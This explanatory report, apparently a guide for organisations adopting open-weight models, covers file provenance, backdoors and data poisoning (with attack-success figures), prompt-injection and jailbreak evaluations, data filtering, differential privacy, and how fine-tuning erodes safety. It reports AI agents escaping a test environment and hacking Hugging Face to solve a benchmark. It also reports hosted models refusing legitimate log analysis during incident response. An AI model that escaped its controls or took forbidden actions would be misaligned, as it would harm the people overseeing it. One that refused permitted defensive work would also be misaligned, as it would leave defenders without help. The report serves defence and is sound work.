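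This protects the agency's computer but does not change the model's behaviour, since a backdoor can be stored in the weights as ordinary numbers. It also covers only the weights file, and some models come with Python scripts that define an unusual architecture, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. The agency should leave that option off or have an engineer read the scripts first.

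### A bill of materials

A bill of materials for a model is an itemised record of what went into it. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends that organisations use one to document the provenance of every model and its datasets. For the benefits agency, a useful entry would contain:

- the model's exact name and version, its developer and its licence
- where and when the agency downloaded it
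- the hash of each file, and whether a signature verified
- any earlier model it descends from, and each conversion or compression since
- what the developer disclosed about the training data
- the agency's own training data and the LoRA file from each run
- the software, with versions, that loads and runs the model
- each test result, with the hash of the weights that the agency tested

Attaching the hash to each test result takes almost no effort and prevents a common confusion about which version was tested. For example, US government evaluators tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. An agency running a more heavily compressed version could not assume that the results applied to its copy.

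The entry on ancestry is hard to fill in accurately when the base model is itself adapted from another model, since the uploader may have named the wrong parent or none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have developed ways to infer from a variant's weights which base model it descends from, and to mark weights so that copies remain identifiable after modification. These methods can expose a false label but presumably not a small malicious change, because the altered model would still resemble its parent.

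### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the model otherwise behaves like a clean one.

Suppose the agency runs n independent tests and the model passes them all. If the model's true failure rate on inputs of that kind were p, the chance of n passes in a row would be:

(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000 this comes to about 5 per cent, so 3,000 clean tests give the agency roughly 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. That confidence applies only to inputs that resemble the tests, and whoever planted a backdoor chose a trigger that ordinary inputs would not contain. Random guessing is also unlikely to find the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10^23 five-word sequences, so a million guesses would have about one chance in 3 ×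 10^17 of hitting a particular one.

Two demonstrations in 2026 suggest that planting a backdoor takes few resources. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers ran the altered model in a coding tool, it disclosed the project's credentials once the trigger appeared. They concluded that almost nothing organisations run today would detect the attack.

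Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory that they use to recall what they learned. Help Net Security also reports that researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor entirely to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. An agency that uses LoRA to fine-tune a model altered this way could carry the altered memory into its own model unchanged.

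In both cases outsiders altered somebody else's model, which is the kind of tampering signatures can detect. The altered Qwen file has a different hash from Alibaba's, so an agency that checked it against Alibaba's manifest would reject it without needing to know about triggers. The check would not catch a backdoor that Alibaba had planted itself, because the signature would still be valid.

### Evidence about the developer

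A backdoor scanner tries to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. Some scanners search for short inputs that abruptly push the model towards strange output. Others look for patterns in the weights, or in the model's internal activity, that clean models lack. An open-weight model allows both, but each approach depends on a guess about what the attacker did. Searching for inputs works best if the trigger is a short, fixed piece of text and the bad output is recognisable as bad. Looking for patterns works only if the new backdoor resembles the ones the developers used to tune the scanner. A scanner built for older architectures also might not examine a built-in memory at all.

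A scanner with low error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones, and that one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, it would on average flag 0.9 backdoored ones and about 20 clean ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A clean result would be useful, because it would lower the odds of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. But detection rates like this are measured on backdoors that researchers planted, and a careful attacker would test against the same scanners.

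In principle, a developer could do better by proving how it trained the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on cryptographic records that would let outsiders verify a model's origins without the developer revealing the details. Even a perfect record would only establish which data and procedure produced the weights, so someone would still have to judge whether the data were harmless.

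For now the agency has to rely mostly on what developers choose to disclose. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies, from 2021 to mid-September 2026, and found them for 31, or 3.6 per cent. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report that relays Reuters, only nine of the 31 had results available by the day of release. The firm stressed that it measured disclosure, and that companies may have run tests they never published. Its method was also strict, since it did not apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it does not show whether developers elsewhere disclose more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, found large differences in safety practice between developers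 and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

### What government evaluators found

Behaviour is the easiest of the three to investigate, because anyone with the weights can run tests. The most prominent tests of foreign models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests,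 compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did much better. The evaluators tested it for agent hijacking, the attack in which a claimant hides instructions in an uploaded letter. They ran each model as an assistant in a simulated office and planted attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. For each of four malicious tasks and three routes, they used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best against that model in a separate set of scenarios. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test used only one malicious task and one route.

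GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and jailbreaking often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, although less often than other Chinese models.

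In these tests, CAISI ran the American models with all the safeguards of the public service switched on, including separate classifiers where the developer used them, and ran the open-weight models with nothing added. CAISI explains that this matches how people would deploy each one, which makes it the right comparison for an agency choosing between an American service and open weights on its own server. The comparison cannot show whether Chinese developers train their models less safely, because it mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the surrounding filters. A fairer test of that would run an American open-weight model and a Chinese one on the same server, with the same filters or none.

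The politics around the evaluations are also a reason for suspicion. Announcing the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the results only showed four American models beating three from one Chinese company, which is too little to support a claim about foreign AI in general, and American models are also foreign to a hospital in Oslo or Nairobi. The measurements seem less politically biased than the framing. In 2025 CAISI found an American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) reported that the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks.

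That evaluation covered only capability and cost, but it shows that how capable a base model appears can depend on who selects the benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, but it matched one released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public. The British AI Security Institute found a somewhat smaller gap on cyber tasks, where it estimated that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months before them (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A lag of half a year would matter little to an agency whose assistant explains entitlement rules.

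The two institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. CAISI reports that it scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of exploit development, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations. The evaluators ran only some of their tests, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on the exploit development benchmark alone. A base model that is good at breaking into systems can do more damage if somebody hijacks it, so the agency has one more reason to limit what its assistant can reach.

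CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A benefits office might never notice, while a school or a foreign ministry certainly would. (An adapting organisation may be able to train some of this out, as several have tried with DeepSeek-R1.)

A model might also write worse code when the prompt mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in the developer's country. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek concern narratives, not code, so they do not show whether this happens. An organisation that wants the model to write software can test for it by writing a few hundred programming tasks in two versions that differ only in the client, such as a regional charity and a banned religious group. It then generates several answers to each version and checks all the code for vulnerabilities in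 the same way. A gap larger than the normal variation between repeated answers would suggest that the client's identity affected the code. It would not prove intent, because training a model to avoid a subject could plausibly impair its other abilities by accident.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the American platform where most developers of open-weight models share them. Many companies and governments also download models from the platform, and someone broke into it in July 2026.

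The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation. They escaped from their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to solve the benchmark they had been given. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed datasets, one of them in a feature that lets a dataset supply its own loading code. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

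Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. According to the company's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed customer content in five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. As far as anyone has established, the hosted weights were unaffected. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder lacked the access to publish one.

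An agency that had verified its model against the developer's signature would not have had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, provided the developer kept the signing key off Hugging Face's servers. An agency with only an unsigned download would have had to trust that investigation, but if it had recorded the file's hash in June, it could have checked in August whether the file on the site had changed. Keeping a verified copy on its own storage also lets an agency rebuild its system while the platform is down.

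The investigation also showed why the choice of model matters. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attackers' data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

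CAISI had counted the fact that GLM-5.2 would work on exploits as a gap in its safeguards, but similar behaviour made the model useful to the defenders. Hugging Face recommends that organisations vet a capable model they can run on their own machines before an incident occurs, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A hospital's security team might reasonably want a more permissive model for responding to incidents than the one its doctors use.

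### Whether the country of origin is a good guide

A November report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. It compares the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, even after the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that it threatened American networks, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The report also has an annex on the Chinese military's cyber force and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

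This is a better argument than the one from test scores because it addresses a question that tests cannot settle. If testing cannot rule out a backdoor, it makes sense to ask who could have planted one and whether a government could have forced them to. Disclosure also matters. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai removed a public list of vulnerabilities found by one of its models and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. He notes, though, that neither Chinese nor American federal law requires developers to disclose serious incidents to the public.

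Microsoft and NVIDIA hold that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. They have a commercial interest in saying so. In July 2026, both joined Hugging Face and 22 others in signing an open letter that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Yet much of the evidence supports their view. An article in Just Security calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak, but test results changed greatly in the space of about a year between two Chinese models, R1-0528 and GLM-5.2. A security company with a rented GPU created the backdoor in Qwen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and Schneier remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

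American models also carry political risk for users in other countries. The newsletter article *The Model You Downloaded* reports that the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended both worldwide until the end of the month because it could not verify users' nationality. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models.

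A model's origin is therefore a poor guide to whether a file is genuine, which the agency can establish from hashes and signatures, and to how the model behaves, which it can measure. Origin is relevant to whether the developer built the model honestly, because the agency has little other evidence about that. How much weight to give it depends on the harm a hidden behaviour could do. The benefits assistant runs without internet access and cannot change records. A backdoor could make it give wrong answers, some of which caseworkers would catch, but it would have no obvious way to send files abroad, so the agency could reasonably choose a Chinese model that passed its tests. A defence ministry that wants an agent to write code for its own networks has far more to lose, and could also reasonably exclude every model from a state it regards as hostile, whatever the test results.

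## Protecting and filtering the training data

The benefits agency cannot change what the base model's developer trained on, but it chooses every example it adds. Its own dataset is therefore the earliest place it can build in security and safety. Deleting a bad example before training takes seconds, but once a model has learned from it, nobody can reliably remove what it learned.

### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

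Data poisoning happens before the finished weights exist, so the developer's hashes and signatures cannot reveal it. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the percentage of the data the attacker controls. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They used a harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger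 phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion:

(250 × 1,680) / (260 × 10^9) ≈ 0.0000016

That is 0.00016 per cent of the data, or about one token in 620,000.

The team's fine-tuning experiments matter more to the agency. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This formula fits their results closely:

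s ≈ 0.86 × n^(−q), where q = 0.86^b

Here s is the share of triggered requests on which the attack works, n is the total number of examples, and b is the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, q shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering.

| Poisoned examples | Success with 3,000 examples in total | Success with 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 7% |
| 20 | 58% | 49% |
| 30 | 79% | 76% |
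| 50 | 86% | 85% |

The exact percentages are not very reliable, since Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model and the training settings. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the answer into German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, raised the number needed.

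In a fine-tuning set of 3,000 past decisions, 1 per cent is 30 poisoned examples, which one employee could write in a day or two. Some attacks may need fewer. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on particular tasks, used ten. In one test, the ten examples contained seven different years, and the poisoned models inserted 39 different years on average, so a filter that searched the answers for the seven planted years would have missed most of them.

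One advantage of a small dataset is that people can read all of it. A random sample of 100 decisions would miss all 30 poisoned ones about 36 per cent of the time, but reading all 3,000 at a minute each is feasible, since it takes 50 hours. Even a full reading only catches examples that look wrong, so it would not stop the insider in the agency's threat model.

### Limits of the constant number

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a simple behaviour in models that hadn't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that such training can largely remove a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, so a defender would need to know what the backdoor does to write them.

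More complex backdoors seem to need more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data is poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, however, the backdoor appeared on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts in a single run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and how far training has progressed. "Near-constant" therefore fairly describes the 2025 experiments but is probably too strong as a general law.

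An outside attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the final training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with an automated program.

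Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, which is a problem for defenders. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer was a 19th-century name no longer in use. When Michael asked about other subjects, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1 per cent of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 ordinary examples, with other user names and modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other users.

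Their explanation is that "Michael" and the bird question always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data links the old-fashioned style to the name rather than the question. The clean examples contain the bird question without the style, so the name becomes the best predictor of the style.

Suppose a contractor supplies the agency with 600 sample conversations that all mention one regional office. The agency could find no problem in a model trained on those conversations alone, but training on them together with the rest of the data could still create a backdoor. The agency should therefore test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that mention each office, supplier and other recurring label in the data.

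### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

Filtering can also keep a model from learning things that its developer considers dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that serves as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 per cent of the pretraining text, pass without further checks.
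2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges dangerous.

The first stage is cheap, so the classifier has to read only a small part of the text. The filtering took an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. (For most of the data, the researchers chose to skip the classifier and drop everything that the blocklist flagged, which also removed many harmless documents.)

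The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and scored at chance level on the harder form of the dangerous-biology test. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, in 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. Training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of those later defences. An organisation that fine-tunes a filtered model for an innocent purpose would thus be much less likely to remove the protection by accident.

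Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. Adding one of the later defences blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages when used together. The tests were also multiple-choice questions put to fairly small models, so they measure factual knowledge and provide little evidence about whether someone could use such a model to do harm.

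Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a useful article could stay in the data without its dangerous parts. They tested the method by filtering out medical content. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about a thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

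The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to know virology but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost anything. The benefits agency could not make its assistant discreet by deleting every indiscreet sentence from its training data.

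### Living with the developer's filter

An organisation that adapts a model inherits the results of these choices with the weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported work on filtering but have not published the details of their methods or how well they work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is typical in that it mentions removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future versions.

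If a developer filters out dangerous virology, the model may be weak in an area where a hospital's infection specialists need help, such as identifying or treating unusual viruses. O'Brien and colleagues found no side effects in their general tests, but they excluded virology from those tests because it overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove, so their finding does not cover the hospital's case. Restoring the knowledge through training would also be hard. The filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens, about six times the 50 million assumed earlier for all of the benefits agency's manuals and decisions.

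The hospital can work around this with retrieval, by putting its treatment guidelines in the prompt, because a filtered model can still use what it reads. To find out whether this is necessary, the hospital can ask the model a few hundred questions from the specialists' daily work, first without the guidelines and then with them. If the model does much better with the guidelines, that would show that it lacks the knowledge but can use it when provided. The knowledge could be missing because of filtering, but also because the model is small or its training data contained little medicine.

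An organisation is worse off if it has the opposite problem, a base model that contains knowledge it should not have. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model tend to fail after a little more training. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability after their strictest data filtering as after a leading removal method. If a ministry must be sure that its model lacks some dangerous knowledge, it should choose a base model whose developer filtered that knowledge out of the training data and published tests of the result.

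### How records leak from a fine-tuning set

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and one way to predict a particular document well is to memorise it. Memorisation is most likely for text that appears many times and for unusual details that the model can't infer from anything else, such as a claimant's reference number. A user who types the opening of a decision on a claim might then get the rest of it, including the claimant's name and diagnosis. An attacker can also learn private information without extracting any text. For example, if a membership inference attack shows that a person's file was in a dataset of disability claims, the attacker learns that the person made a claim.

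The agency can measure the first kind of leak by inventing 20 claimants, adding their files to a test copy of the dataset, training a model on that copy, and checking how often the model completes the invented reference numbers. If the model fails to complete them, that is reassuring, but more skilful attempts to extract the numbers might still succeed.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

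P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget. A smaller ε protects privacy better but requires more noise. δ allows a small departure from the guarantee and should be well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

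To see what ε means, suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anna's file was in the data. Leaving δ aside, studying the model can raise that to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

| ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Researchers often use privacy budgets (ε) that give only weak guarantees. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), for example, used budgets of 8 and 16. Even at 8, the stricter of the two, the guarantee rules out almost nothing in the worst case.

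The usual method changes ordinary training in four ways:

1. The software computes the gradient for each example separately. A gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that would make the model fit that example better.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C, so that no example can pull the model further than C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C, large enough to hide the contribution of any one example.
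4. It updates the weights with the noisy result and keeps a running total of the privacy budget spent.

Clipping and noise both discard information. The model therefore learns less from each example and ends up less accurate (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*). Large batches help because the software adds the noise once per batch, whatever the batch's size. An agency with 3,000 examples cannot make its batches very large, so models trained on small datasets lose the most accuracy.

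The measured loss of accuracy from private training varies widely. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found accuracy drops of 40 per cent or more on clinical text. In its own comparison, distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, kept more of the accuracy. In finance, *When FinTech Meets Privacy* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning came close to ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets, even with a small ε. Hospitals should not expect so small a loss. One plausible reason for the difference is that clipping and noise suppress the influence of rare cases, which medicine depends on heavily, while judging the tone of financial news relies on common patterns.

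It is also unclear how much practical protection a strict privacy budget adds. *LLM-CEG* (2026) found that the success of membership inference attacks changed little between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8. Known attacks may be too weak to exploit the looser setting. A guarantee with a small ε also holds against attacks not yet invented, which is a good reason to use one for records that stay sensitive for decades.

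The privacy guarantee can be weaker than it appears. It covers a single record, so if Anna has six decisions in the data, the ε that applies to her as a person is up to six times as large. Privacy loss also adds up with retraining, and in the simplest accounting, four quarterly runs on the same files at ε = 2 amount to ε = 8. The agency can treat all of a claimant's files as one record and plan its privacy budget for the years it expects to keep retraining.

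For the benefits agency, the redaction already in its threat model is probably the better first step, because the assistant can learn how the rules apply without personal details. Differential privacy makes more sense for a hospital with hundreds of thousands of notes, where the sensitive details are part of what the model has to learn.

### Controls on the agency's own dataset

**Access.** Staff who contribute decisions should be able to add them to an intake folder but not edit the training set. The two approvers from the threat model move examples from the folder into the training set, and neither should approve their own contributions. These restrictions are still needed with differential privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals but does not protect the training files.

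**Versioning.** Each training run should use a frozen copy of the data, with the copy's hash stored beside the resulting LoRA file. If someone later finds that a contributor planted examples, the agency can identify every model trained on them, delete the examples and retrain from the untouched base model. Retraining takes hours for a small LoRA run, whereas the base model's developer would have to repeat months of pretraining to remove planted examples from its own model.

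**Provenance.** ETSI's records of where public data came from are a good start, but the agency should also label every example with its contributor, source system, date and any changes the redaction software made. A few dozen examples can be enough for an attack, so the approvers should look for small clusters, such as 30 decisions from one person that share an odd phrase or all grant the same unusual exception. The agency can also train a second model without one contributor's examples and compare the two models' answers.

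**Duplicate removal.** Repeated text encourages memorisation and gives its author extra influence. Exact copies are easy to find by hash. Software can find near-copies by comparing the five-word sequences in two documents and dividing the number they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. Standard paragraphs in official letters can inflate this score. Suppose two decisions have 400 sequences each and share 300, so their similarity is 300/500, or 60 per cent. If 250 of the shared sequences come from standard paragraphs, removing those paragraphs first reduces the similarity to 50/250, or 20 per cent, which shows that the two cases are quite different. Without that step, the agency might delete hundreds of useful decisions as duplicates.

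**Separation from test data.** A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. Splitting documents at random does not prevent this, because an appeal decision usually repeats much of the original one. The agency should put all of a claimant's documents on the same side of the split and take the test cases from a later period than the training cases. The people who write training examples should not see the test set, and a program should search the training data for passages from the test set before each training run.

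## How fine-tuning for a field weakens a model's safety

Training a model on harmless material from a field can make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The benefits agency could approve every document in its training set, keep the set secure, and still end up with a less safe assistant than the one it downloaded.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect on three open-weight models. They trained each model on school maths problems and, in separate runs, on plain-English questions paired with the matching database queries. They then sent the models malicious instructions and had a classifier judge the answers. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that led the model to produce the harmful content. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

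| Training data | Model | Before | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Maths | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% |
| Database queries | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Database queries | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

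The paper also gives a figure of 21.8 per cent for Qwen after five epochs of training on database queries. The database query set is several times larger than the maths set, so some of the difference between their results may come from the amount of training rather than its content.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed this loss of safety. After five epochs of fine-tuning on database queries, Llama's score on that task had risen from 26.4 to 98.3 per cent, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had risen from 68.5 to 68.8.

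### The 2023 discovery and later checks

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported the problem in their 2023 paper *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The ten harmful examples that cost $0.20 come from this paper. Their summary for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), describes their experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat.

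After training on the ten examples, the models answered requests for malware and bomb-making instructions, which none of the examples had covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed the models' safeguards in general rather than teaching them anything new. They next wrote examples with no explicitly harmful content, designed only to make the model more responsive to its user. Moderation tools did not flag these examples, and between 10 and 100 were enough to make a model comply with a broad range of harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on popular, entirely harmless datasets, which also weakened safety, though less than in the other two experiments.

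Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the test of harmless training data on newer models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 everyday questions and answers, with any questions about safety left out. To account better for chance, they trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. They then gave every version of the models 440 unsafe requests. After fine-tuning, the models fulfilled a substantially larger share of these requests in all four combinations.

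OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after the same kind of training. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service, whose log included a reference to a safety evaluation.

### Medical models compared with their originals

The best evidence about real adaptations comes from medicine, where developers have published many specialised models along with the general models they started from.

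*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on medical ethics in Japanese. The researchers started from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, such as those on informed consent and end-of-life care. For each guideline, five language models each wrote ten questions that violated it, 3,350 in all. The researchers kept the 1,935 questions that at least two of five other models refused to answer. They then had models turn these into conversations that begin innocently and escalate, using seven strategies such as presenting the request as historical research or fiction. The final test has 2,345 conversations of three turns each.

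Two language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged the two scores. Two of the medical models, both from the developer Intelligent Internet, started from general models that were also in the test:

| Size | General model | Score | Medical derivative | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B | 5.60 | II-Medical-8B | 4.50 | −1.10 |
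| 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-32B | 6.40 | II-Medical-32B-Preview | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Random scoring errors are unlikely to explain these gaps. When three people scored 327 of the answers, their combined scores differed from the automatic ones by 1.51 points on average. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over the roughly 7,000 answers from each model. A systematic bias could still distort the gaps, for instance if the scoring models gave lower scores to the medical models' writing style. The choice of questions might also have slightly favoured the general models, because the refusals of five models decided which questions stayed in the test, and one of those five was a larger Qwen3 model.

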